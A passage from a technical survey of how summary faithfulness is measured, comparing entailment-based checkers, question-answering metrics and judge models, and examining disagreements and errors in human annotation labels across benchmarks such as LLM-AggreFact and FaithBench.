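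The other way to improve a checker is to train it on examples that look more like the task. Kryściński and colleagues did this for FactCC, which compares one summary sentence with the whole article. They generated training examples automatically from sentences in CNN and Daily Mail stories. For correct examples, they paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back. For incorrect ones, they swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not". FactCC scored 74.2% on the test where the MultiNLI model had scored 51.5%.

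FactCC did not transfer well to the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, scoring 57.6% when Laban and colleagues tested it on them. This may be because the rules that generated its training examples took replacement names and numbers from the same article, so no incorrect example contained a name or number from outside the article. Most of the errors in the BBC summaries involved names or numbers that were not in the article.

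*TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) tested how well individual checkers work across 11 human-labelled datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and claims for fact-checking. It measured AUC, the percentage chance that a random consistent text scores higher than a random inconsistent one. The simpler version of SummaC scored 81.4, and an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, which compared whole texts without splitting them, scored 81.5. A smaller model trained in the same way scored 76.8, so size could make up for not splitting. Averaging the scores of SummaC, the larger NLI model and a question-answering metric raised the AUC to 86.0, since the three tended to fail on different examples.

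Some of the remaining errors were mistakes in the labels. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 cases where all three methods were marked wrong and found that the human label was wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 cases, only 10 labels were wrong.

AlignScore, from 2023, used larger passages and was trained on far more data, 4.7 million examples that its developers converted from seven tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and scores each summary sentence against every chunk. Like the simpler SummaC, it then keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. The whole ibuprofen source fits in one chunk, so the two sentences behind the 55% claim stay together. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) tested both systems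 on the eight TRUE datasets least like their training data. AlignScore had an AUC of 82.0, compared with 78.7 for SummaC.

Much of AlignScore's training data was unnecessary. Wang and colleagues removed poor examples, kept about a tenth of the rest, added some with altered names and numbers, and trained a different base model on this smaller set. The new model averaged an AUC of 83.1 over four benchmarks, compared with 79.6 for AlignScore.

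### MiniCheck and evidence in two places

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, built training examples around the problem that makes SummaC fail on the 55% claim. For each fact in a claim, they had GPT-4 write two sentences that imply the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a passage containing both sentences as a supported example, and rewrote it without one of them as an unsupported example.

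For the ibuprofen trial, the method would pair the claim "Pain fell in 55% of participants" with one passage that gives both 66 and 120 and another that omits the 120. A model must combine the two numbers to tell the examples apart. Unlike in FactCC's unsupported examples, the passage fails to establish the claim without contradicting it, so MiniCheck learns from claims that add information to their source. Tang and colleagues made further examples by deleting sentences from real documents.

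To compare checkers, they combined ten human-labelled datasets into a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. Most of its claims come from language models, and include summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and answers that someone matched with evidence afterwards. These were the results:

| Checker | Training examples | Cost of checking 13,000 claims | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, learned version | 381,000 | $0.85 | 62.1% |
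| SummaC, maximum and mean | 371,000 | $0.85 | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 4.7 million | $0.20 | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, largest version | 35,000 | $0.24 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | Not given | $107 | 75.3% |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Its lead over AlignScore comes partly from the larger size of its biggest version, but the new training examples also helped. When Tang and colleagues trained AlignScore on 14,000 of them, its score rose from 70.4% to 72.7%.

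The learned version of SummaC scored highest on its own benchmark but below the simpler version in Tang and colleagues' test. That test used new material, and Tang and colleagues did not tune a threshold for each dataset as Laban and colleagues had. The learned version's use of bins may also have lowered its performance, because the bins hold counts, so a longer source can change the score even when a claim has the same support.

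Splitting the summary more finely made only a small difference. Tang and colleagues broke each sentence into atomic facts, usually two to four, and accepted a sentence only if every fact passed. AlignScore gained 1.1 points, GPT-4 gained 0.3 and MiniCheck lost 1.4, and the method needed two to four times as many checks.

Tamber and colleagues also compared checking whole summaries with checking each claim separately. Splitting summaries into claims raised the larger AlignScore model's average score from 58.3% to 65.2%, but lowered the score of Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck, from 73.5% to 71.2%. Weaker models benefit because each claim is simpler than the whole summary, but every extra check adds a chance of rejecting a true claim.

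The open version of HHEM, Vectara's detector, gained only about a point from splitting. It was the smallest model in the comparison but did better than several much larger ones. Vectara uses a threshold of 0.5 for HHEM, as Tang and colleagues do for MiniCheck. Later versions of HHEM accept longer texts and more languages. Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential, which makes its performance harder to explain, but the open version was trained partly on RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled model outputs.

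### The strongest checkers of 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* has since added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset. Bespoke-MiniCheck led the leaderboard for a time, with a score of 77.4% according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* page. By November 2026, decision models held the top five places. These models take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. They are general-purpose, but given a source and a claim, they do the same job as an NLI model.

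The best of them, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for a system that queries two decision models about each part of a claim and, unless both confidently accept the claim, also queries a general-purpose model. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells the system. Their confidence interval is about two points wide, so the ranking of the top systems means little.

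Progress since MiniCheck has been modest, especially on summaries. On the ten original datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4% accuracy, compared with MiniCheck's 74.7%. On the four that consist of summaries, it averages 75.5%, compared with 73.8%. It does slightly worse than MiniCheck on summaries of CNN articles, though that dataset has only 57 unsupported claims. Its largest gain is on sentences from Wikipedia, where its accuracy is 87.1%, compared with MiniCheck's 72.2%.

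A cheaper checker can match a frontier model's balanced accuracy and still accept more unsupported claims. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Do Rosario and Atef compared the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracies were statistically indistinguishable, and Jev cost 187 times less, but it accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. For someone who wants to keep additions out of a summary, that difference matters more than the similar balanced accuracy.

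Other recent checkers are small models that explain their verdicts. *FaithLens* (2025) describes one trained first on synthetic examples with explanations, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and good explanations. The model in *ThinknCheck* (2026) has a billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It was trained on 24,100 examples from LLM-AggreFact's development data, limited to those where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label. That filter removed about a fifth of the data, presumably including mislabeled examples and many of the hardest cases.

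### Long sources, numbers and pronouns

Summaries of long sources are harder to check. Honovich and colleagues found that their three best methods all did worse when the source exceeded 200 tokens. In Hobbs and Hinson's results, one of the decision models, used alone, had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on sources of 800 words or more. The short and long sources come from different datasets, so length may not be the only cause.

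Splitting a summary into sentences still helps with long articles. On the CNN summaries, that decision model caught 21 of the 57 unsupported claims when it judged each summary whole, and the full GauntletScore system caught 33. The system was right on 15 CNN summaries that the decision model alone got wrong, in eight cases because it checked the summary's sentences one at a time.

Numbers cause errors in both directions. Wang and colleagues gave AlignScore a source with mountain elevations of "about 2,000 ft". A claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. In another case, changing "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" barely lowered the score. GauntletScore uses a fixed rule to compare the numbers in a claim with those in its source, but the rule rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. A rule that simply looked for each number in the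 source would also reject the 55% claim, because "55" isn't there.

Pronouns are a problem mainly when passages are short. A checker that processes one sentence at a time cannot determine what "them" refers to in "Pain scores fell in 66 of them." Longer passages usually solve this for pronouns in the source. For pronouns in the summary, Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite claims so that each made sense alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but did not improve accuracy for any checker they tested. They suggest that models can often infer what a pronoun refers to because the claim and the source share a topic.

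Claims that draw on several passages are harder to check. Tang and colleagues give an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker, Lin, reports that some airlines consider both weather and labor problems out of their control. The other, Trippler, accepts this for weather but not for labor. A model's summary said that airlines blame both weather and labor problems "but experts disagree". To find the error, a checker has to split the disagreement into two claims and compare each with both speakers' remarks.

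MiniCheck's training helps with claims that depend on several passages when those passages are close together. LLM-AggreFact has few claims whose evidence lies far apart, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a checker can handle a 32,000-token document from Vectara's leaderboard.

Checkers can also do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. *PremiseCheck* (2026) reports that Bespoke-MiniCheck had an AUC of 59.5, where guessing would give 50, on 6,466 peer-review comments, 308 of which contained factual errors about the paper under review. The task is hard for other systems too, and the PremiseCheck method reached only 63.0.

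### Choosing a threshold

Someone must set a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. Laban and colleagues chose a threshold for each dataset using labelled examples from it. Tang and colleagues used 0.5 throughout because they wanted a checker that would work on new material without tuning. They note that most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. The LLM-AggreFact maintainers still recommend that users try tuning the threshold for their own documents.

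The right threshold depends on how common unsupported claims are, and balanced accuracy doesn't account for this. RAGTruth has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore accepts 84.9% of the supported claims and catches 90.8% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. It correctly flags about 1,150 claims and wrongly flags about 2,280, so about two out of three warnings are false. The decision model alone has a lower balanced accuracy, 85.8%, but about half of its warnings are right, so an editor who has to check every warning might prefer it.

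False alarms also inflate measured hallucination rates. Estimating the rate in RAGTruth from GauntletScore's flags gives 21%, compared with 8% from the human labels. False alarms may also inflate the rates on Vectara's leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson report that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% there in October 2026. But false alarms probably don't account for most of those figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a rate of 3.3% in late 2025, so the detector cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 3% of that model's clean summaries. Unless the detector raises many more false alarms on other models' summaries, the higher rates mostly reflect real differences between the models' summaries.

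## How does a question-answering metric check a summary?

A question-answering metric generates questions from a summary, answers them from the source, and measures how well those answers match the summary. If the summary is faithful, any question it answers should get the same answer from the source. Because the metric tests one phrase at a time, rather than a whole sentence as an entailment model does, a reader can see from the questions which phrases failed. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) and *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) presented two early versions, the second of which is called QAGS.

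The metric first picks phrases from the summary, usually names and noun phrases. For each phrase, a model writes a question that has the phrase as its answer. Another model then answers the question using only the source, and the metric compares the two answers. The summary's score is the average over its n questions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_1(a_i, b_i)$$

Here a_i is the phrase from the summary and b_i is the answer from the source. F₁ is the token overlap between them:

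$$F_1(a,b) = \frac{2 \times \text{number of words in common}}{\text{words in } a + \text{words in } b}$$

A question scores 1 if the answers from the summary and the source use the same words, and 0 if they share no words or the source has no answer. Most versions also drop a question if the answering model can't answer it from the summary, since the question is then probably badly written.

### The ibuprofen summary again

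This example uses the same three-sentence summary as before: "The maker of the tablets funded the study. Pain fell in 55% of participants. The trial was randomized." The questions and source answers below are made up, and the overlap calculation ignores the word "the".

| Phrase in the summary | Question | Answer from the source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker of the tablets | Who funded the study? | The company that makes the tablets | 0.29 |
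| the study | What did the maker of the tablets fund? | the study | 1.00 |
| Pain | What fell in 55% of participants? | Pain scores | 0.67 |
| 55% | In what share of participants did pain fall? | 66 of them | 0.00 |
| The trial | What was randomized? | The trial | 1.00 |

The summary scores 0.59, but for the wrong reasons. The 55% claim is faithful but scores 0 because "55%" and "66 of them" have no words in common. If the summary had wrongly said "56 of them", that phrase would have scored 0.67. The only invented sentence scores 1 because its one noun phrase is "the trial", so the metric never tests the word "randomized". An answering model that can reply "unanswerable" might catch this, but one that must always answer will probably answer "the trial".

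Mismatched wording is common. Wang, Cho and Lewis checked 400 QAGS questions about BBC summaries by hand, and in 8% of cases both answers were right but overlap failed to match them. For example, a summary placed mummified birds in "ancient Egypt" and the article placed them in "six separate catacombs". Durmus and colleagues found the same problem in 16% of a sample of 100.

The answering model was a larger source of error in QAGS. It answered 32.5% of the 400 questions incorrectly when it used the article, but only 1.75% when it used the much shorter summary.

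### From FEQA to QAFactEval

FEQA and QAGS follow nearly the same steps. FEQA treats the phrase from the summary as the right answer, while QAGS answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the two answers. QAGS uses 20 questions per summary. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, its correlation with human judgments rose from 0.41 with 10 questions to 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50.

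Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions drawn from the source, which measure coverage. For the ibuprofen trial, one such question would be "Why did two participants stop early?" A summary that leaves out the nausea can't answer it. If w_q is the importance of question q, and p_q is the probability that the summary contains no answer to it, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_q w_q\,(1 - p_q)}{\sum_q w_q}$$

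A model learns the weights from the kinds of questions that human summaries usually answer. The formula doesn't depend on wording, so a summary that uses "ACL" gets credit when the source uses "Association for Computational Linguistics". But it also doesn't check whether the answer is right, so a summary that wrongly gave dizziness as the reason for the two early exits would still count as covering the point.

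QuestEval's final score is the harmonic mean of coverage and the score from the summary's questions. Including coverage makes it a worse measure of faithfulness than the second score alone. On one set of annotated summaries, the final score had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of consistency with the article, compared with 0.47 for the score from the summary's questions. The final score correlated better with ratings of relevance (0.39 compared with 0.22), as expected, since it includes coverage.

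In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) replaced the method's components one at a time. Their best combination had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on validation data. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when they replaced its trained answer-comparison model with token overlap, and to 66.4% when they asked only about names, since the summaries contained only about three names each. The choice of question-writing model also mattered a great deal. The best one wrote long, clumsy questions that reused much of the summary's wording, such as "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" This question was easier for the answering model than a shorter, fluent version, presumably because it gave more context.

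Replacing the answering model made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 75.7% and 77.4%. That seems at odds with the 32.5% error rate in QAGS, but Fabbri and colleagues used the same model throughout to decide whether the source contained an answer. That decision mattered, since accuracy fell to 72.1% without the rule that an unanswerable question scores 0.

The table gives each metric's correlation with human judgments of faithfulness.

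| Metric | Questions come from | Answer comparison | CNN and Daily Mail | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | Summary | Token overlap | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| QAGS | Summary | Token overlap | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| QuestEval | Summary and source | Token overlap, or whether the summary has an answer | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| QAFactEval | Summary | Trained model | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The last three rows use the same human judgments, collected by Wang, Cho and Lewis. The QuestEval and QAFactEval figures come from Fabbri and colleagues. FEQA's figures come from a different and probably harder set, which left out sentences copied from the article. For QAGS's BBC figure, Wang, Cho and Lewis put the journalist's opening sentence back into each article before giving it to the annotators and the metric, because without that sentence's names and facts, errors had been too hard to identify.

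### Right answers to invented questions

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues tested a question-answering metric on summaries of BBC articles and found a correlation of 0.044 with faithfulness, compared with 0.431 for entailment. One problem was that summaries with hallucinated content sometimes led to questions that the article answered as expected. For example, a system wrote that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question generated from this sentence was what type of mine had collapsed, and the article gave the expected answer, coal. The question did not test the part of the sentence that annotators had marked as hallucinated. Maynez and colleagues also suspected that their question-generation model, which was trained on human-written text, worked poorly on machine-written summaries.

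The 0.044 probably reflects this early implementation more than the method itself. When Fabbri and colleagues tested later metrics on the BBC annotations from the same study, QAFactEval had a correlation of 0.29 and QuestEval 0.45, while an entailment model that compared sentence pairs had 0.18. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Fabbri and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, while Maynez and colleagues compared rankings. Still, the later results show that question-answering metrics can do better than chance on these summaries.

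An invented detail can also make the metric reject a phrase that the source supports. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) describes a summary about someone who had collected matchbox labels "for the past 15 years". The labels were in the article but the 15 years were not. The metric generated the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?", which a good answering model should classify as unanswerable from the article. The metric then marks "matchbox labels" as the error.

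This matters most to someone who wants to find and fix errors, and locating errors was supposed to be the method's advantage. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval correctly accepted 92.8% of supported phrases when the question contained no unsupported words, but 65.4% when it contained an extrinsic hallucination. Kamoi and colleagues also tried a trivial rule that accepts any word that appears in the source, and it located errors better than both QuestEval and QAFactEval on all three of their datasets. Questions written by people didn't solve the problem either, because a question long enough to give the answering model the context it needs is likely to repeat something false.

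The test was generous because it covered only names and noun phrases. About a quarter of the unsupported words fell outside those phrases, as "randomized" does in the ibuprofen summary.

### Accuracy and cost compared with entailment

Researchers who introduce a metric tend to find that their own type of metric works best. Durmus and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.32 for FEQA on CNN and Daily Mail sentences and 0.03 for an entailment model. Laban and colleagues then found that SummaC performed much better than FEQA and QuestEval, and Fabbri and colleagues found that QAFactEval performed better than SummaC.

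*FIZZ* (2024) introduced another metric and tested all the main earlier ones, so its comparison of those earlier metrics involved less conflict of interest. It used stronger models' summaries from the benchmark in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), which combines nine annotated datasets. The table shows balanced accuracy on the older SummaC benchmark and on these newer summaries, along with speed where Laban and colleagues measured it.

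| Checker | Method | SummaC benchmark | Newer summaries | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | Questions | 58.7% | Not tested | 34 |
| QuestEval | Questions | 69.4% | 64.9% | 23 |
| QAFactEval | Questions | 77.8% | 65.9% | Not tested |
| SummaC, learned version | Entailment | 74.4% | 63.0% | 433 |
| AlignScore | Mostly entailment | Not tested | 66.1% | Not tested |

Fabbri and colleagues measured QAFactEval's 77.8% after correcting the labels in one of the six datasets. SummaC scored 74.3% with the same corrected labels, so the correction doesn't explain QAFactEval's lead. On the newer summaries, the four checkers with results scored within about three points of one another, and the margins of error are about that large, so neither method is clearly more accurate.

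The difference in speed is much clearer. On the same graphics card, SummaC would need a little over a minute for 503 news articles and QuestEval about 22 minutes. QuestEval could save some of that time by writing one version of each question instead of the default 20, which lowered its average correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.356 to 0.344. It would still have to write questions before answering them, while an entailment model only has to score pairs of texts.

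Combining the two methods can help, as it did in *TRUE*. A combination of QAFactEval and SummaC, tuned on human labels, reached 79.5% on the SummaC benchmark.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use question-answering metrics, but entailment models and judge models now seem to be more common for scoring faithfulness. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), for example, uses SummaC and AlignScore. *Faithful by Design* (2026) uses a small NLI model to score 1,800 clinical-trial summaries written for three audiences. Two papers are too few to establish how common each method is, but QAFactEval would once have been an obvious candidate for both evaluations.

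Questions are still used in other ways to check summaries. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), a judge model scores a summary from 0 to 10 on each of several fixed questions about its faithfulness. Because these questions aren't drawn from the summary's facts, they can't repeat claims the summary made up.

In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024), Cattan, Roit and colleagues also use questions to locate errors, but they don't answer them from the source. They split a sentence into very small question-answer pairs, and a person or an entailment model decides whether the source supports each pair. One of their example summaries mentions "a man who died of measles", but the article says that he had measles when he died and that the cause of death was still unknown. *Q²* (2021), an older metric designed for dialogue,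 generates the question "Who died of measles?" and marks "a man" as wrong. Cattan and colleagues separate "Who died? A man", which the article supports, from "How did someone die? From measles", which it doesn't. They find 7 of 12 pairs supported in the whole summary, while the older metric accepts 1 of 5. Their rejected pairs identify the error more precisely, though the higher score is not necessarily a better measure of the summary.

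Coverage can now be measured without questions too. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method where a language model extracts claims from the article, then checks whether the summary supports each one. The result depends on what the model extracts as a claim. GPT-4o extracted 22 claims per article on average and Gemma-27b only 14, so the two models could give the same summary different coverage scores.

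Medical summaries for the public suit question answering better, because their writers often add explanations. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) examines 200 human-written summaries of medical research, mostly from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Annotators classed 44% of the sentences as explanations, and about two-thirds of those had no matching sentence in the scientific abstract, so a check against the abstract alone would probably reject them.

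PlainQAFact first classifies each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an explanation. It answers questions about simplifications using only the abstract. For explanations, it also uses passages retrieved from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. These extra sources raised its AUC from 72.7 to 81.0 on summaries made up only of explanations. In the earlier formula, this expands K only for explanations. The metric therefore measures something between faithfulness and factuality, and a high score doesn't mean that the abstract supports the summary.

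On complete summaries, PlainQAFact and the older QAFactEval both had an AUC of 96.4, compared with 92.5 for AlignScore, 74.1 for SummaC and 99.2 for GPT-4o as a judge. The checkers would probably score lower in real use, because GPT-4o created the false summaries by altering true ones. On summaries that language models wrote themselves, PlainQAFact's AUC fell to 66.1, below SummaC's 82.5 and QuestEval's 86.4. You and Guo attribute much of this drop to incomplete labels in that dataset. The dataset also has only 33 false summaries, so the margins of error are wide.

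## Do human annotators and judge models agree on what is supported?

People usually agree about claims that plainly paraphrase a source or plainly depart from it, but they often disagree about claims that need background knowledge. Judge models have trouble with the same claims. On difficult summaries, the better judges catch about 70% to 80% of the errors that people marked. All the accuracy figures for checkers are based on human labels, so bad labels can make a good checker look poor.

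### The generic hearer

A widely used standard for these labels is Rashkin and colleagues' Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A standalone proposition s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". For example, if P gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, the claim that he was 25 at the time is attributable to P, because a hearer can work out his age from the two dates.

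The generic hearer is an idealization, as Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge. Real annotators differ in what they know and how strictly they apply the test. The study's nine annotators worked full-time in Hyderabad, India, and had no background in linguistics. They first decided whether an output made sense without the source, then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. Five annotators judged each example, and the majority decided the verdict. They could flag a source that required expert knowledge instead of rating it. Agreement was moderate to high, but the figures leave out flagged ratings, and so exclude some of the cases where background knowledge matters most.

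Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets, which a summary in Ding and colleagues' data reports as six Masters wins, show why this matters. A majority vote on that sentence mostly measures how many annotators follow golf. If a share q of the pool does, and five people drawn at random vote by what they know, the sentence passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{5-k}$$

This probability is 16% if three in ten annotators know golf and 84% if seven in ten do, even though the source and summary are the same. The vote has in effect set K, the permitted background knowledge, without anyone choosing it.

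### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, gave annotators labels for borderline cases. They took articles from Vectara's first leaderboard and kept those whose summaries five automatic detectors had disagreed about most. Eleven annotators, about half graduate students and half machine learning engineers, marked every suspicious passage in 750 summaries. Two or three people read each summary. In a pilot run, many articles required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators didn't have, so Bao and colleagues removed such articles. The article about Nicklaus evidently stayed in, since Ding and colleagues took it from this dataset.

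Annotators chose among three labels for a suspicious passage:

- **Benign:** clearly absent from the article, but supported by world knowledge, common sense or reasoning, so that a reader would accept or welcome it.
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- **Unwanted:** a contradiction of the article, or an addition that is not factual either.

In a summary of the ibuprofen trial, the sentence about non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs would presumably be benign.

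Whether benign additions count as errors affects which models look faithful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted content in 48% of its summaries, which tied it for third among ten models. When questionable and benign content also counted, its rate rose to 83% and it fell to seventh, while GPT-3.5-Turbo moved from second to first.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

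Here D_o is how much the annotators disagreed and D_e is how much they would have disagreed by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 for the choice between consistent and unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.679 when benign was a third option, and to 0.582 when questionable was the third option and benign summaries counted as consistent.

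Those figures describe agreement after discussion. Annotators first worked alone, with an alpha sometimes as low as 0, and then met to resolve their differences, though they could keep their original label if they felt confident in it. Discussion probably improved the labels, since people pointed out errors that others had missed, but 0.749 overstates how well two people working separately would agree.

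The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, and most were near 50%. They deliberately made the test hard by picking articles on which detectors disagreed, and several of those detectors were among the ones they tested.

### Errors in the labels

Ding and colleagues argue that "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective to apply consistently, and they list FaithBench labels they think are wrong. In one case, an article describes the 46th year of the Booker Prize without naming the year, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the annotators marked that as consistent, though a reader needs outside knowledge to infer the year. Ding and colleagues' own label, Out-Dependent, requires a web page that supports the claim, which is easier to check than whether a reader would welcome the claim.

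Not all of their corrections are convincing. In another article, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary has Turkey refer to Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators unanimously marked this as unwanted. Ding and colleagues say "its" is ambiguous, but most readers would take it to mean Turkey's. They also thank a colleague for correcting dozens of errors in their own dataset, so even specialists with a strict procedure make many mistakes.

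Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such mistakes in 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models checked each claim and explained their verdicts. If a model disagreed with the human label and three judge models found its reasoning sound, two people reviewed the claim. Of the 344 claims they reviewed, the label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the 1,749), the model was wrong in 68, and 159 (9.1% of the 1,749) were ambiguous.

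Only a fifth of the ambiguous claims depended mainly on background knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. More often, the source was incomplete or indirect, for instance giving only part of a name that the claim gave in full, or the wording could be read two ways. About a tenth depended on rounding, such as whether "1000" is a fair report of 1000.3. A benchmark that stated precisely what background knowledge (K) it assumes would therefore still have many disputed labels.

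The corrections especially affected the dataset of claims from summaries of CNN articles, where the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. Recent checkers have improved little on that dataset, and bad labels may be part of the reason.

After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed ambiguous claims, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine models, behind several larger general-purpose ones. The review method may have contributed to this, because they reviewed a label only if a general-purpose language model's output disagreed with it, so mistakes that those models shared with the annotators went uncorrected. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their combined 16% to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the sample.

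Models can also introduce errors into human labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, examined an earlier benchmark, UniSumEval, whose annotators had seen one model's verdict before giving their own. Two experts relabelled 624 of its sentences. Measured against the experts' labels, the original labels had a balanced accuracy of 80%, and 95% of the wrong ones matched the model's verdict. Annotators who all copy the same verdict will agree with one another, so high agreement doesn't guarantee accurate labels.

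Min and colleagues instead showed annotators an argument that the source supported the sentence, an argument that it didn't, and a review of both, all written by a language model. The resulting labels had a balanced accuracy of 93%. The annotators still disagreed a good deal, with an alpha of 0.67 for news and 0.46 for medical literature.

### One label for a whole summary

Many benchmarks have a single human label per summary. A summary usually counts as faithful only if every sentence is, so its label should equal its lowest sentence label. If the three-sentence ibuprofen summary has one invented sentence, its sentence labels are 1, 1 and 0, with a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. *Averaging Bias* tests whether human labels are closer to the minimum or the mean.

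Five judge models labelled every sentence in four benchmarks, and the researchers correlated the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence labels with its human label. On two benchmarks, the mean correlated better for all five judges. One of these was HaluEval, the biggest benchmark, where the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, had correlations of 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the other two benchmarks, the mean correlated better for three of the five judges.

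Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, since one false alarm changes a minimum completely but a mean only slightly. To rule this out, the researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand and showed that the judges' error rates were low enough for the comparison to be valid. They also checked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

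HaluEval's results are less informative about annotators than its 20,000 summaries suggest, because its reference summaries come from CNN and Daily Mail pages and some of the errors are stray text from the websites. On the other benchmarks, it is unclear whether annotators forgive errors or miss them. An annotator who overlooks one bad sentence in a five-sentence summary but notices three would also produce labels that resemble an average.

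In either case, the wrong kind of checker scores well against the labels. The simpler version of SummaC averages its sentence scores, so it passes a summary with one invented sentence if the others are well supported, and this counts as correct when the labels have the same fault. Splitting summaries into sentences doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers compared human sentence labels with judgments of the smaller claims inside each sentence, the mean of those judgments again matched the labels better than the minimum did, for every judge and both datasets.

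### Judge models

A judge model needs no training on labelled pairs, and an evaluator can change the judge's rule by editing the prompt. But the prompt also affects accuracy. On FaithBench, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 52.2% with a long prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 56.2% with a short one and 62.3% in RAGAS, a system that checks each claim separately.

Ding and colleagues gave judge models their label definitions and tested the models on VeriGray, leaving out the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and caught 71% of the unfaithful sentences. MiniCheck 7B had a balanced accuracy of 60.8% and caught 25.7%. MiniCheck 7B scores 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, so a checker's accuracy on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

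GPT-5 had an advantage in this test. It was the only judge tested that was also one of the five models whose objections led Ding and colleagues to review their labels, so some labels may have changed in its favour. For this reason, Seo and colleagues left models that had flagged errors out of their rankings.

When Ding and colleagues tested the judge models on Out-Dependent sentences, the models mostly labeled them faithful. Giving GPT-5 passages from the web pages that annotators had used made its Out-Dependent labels more accurate, but it still missed about as many of these sentences.

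### Showing the judge earlier labels

FaithJudge, from Tamber and colleagues, shows a judge model nine of the ten summaries of a FaithBench article, with the passages that people marked and the labels they chose, and asks it to assess the tenth. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% balanced accuracy with these examples. The best result without examples was 68.8%, also from o3-mini.

The examples help partly because different models make similar mistakes with the same article. If people have already marked a misleading phrase in three summaries, the judge can look for it in a fourth. Showing it more examples made it catch more hallucinations but also raise slightly more false alarms. FaithJudge is therefore useful for testing new models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't check a summary of a document that nobody has annotated.

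The 84.0% covers only summaries that were clearly consistent or unwanted. Results for all four labels were as follows:

| Human label | Judge: consistent | Judge: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
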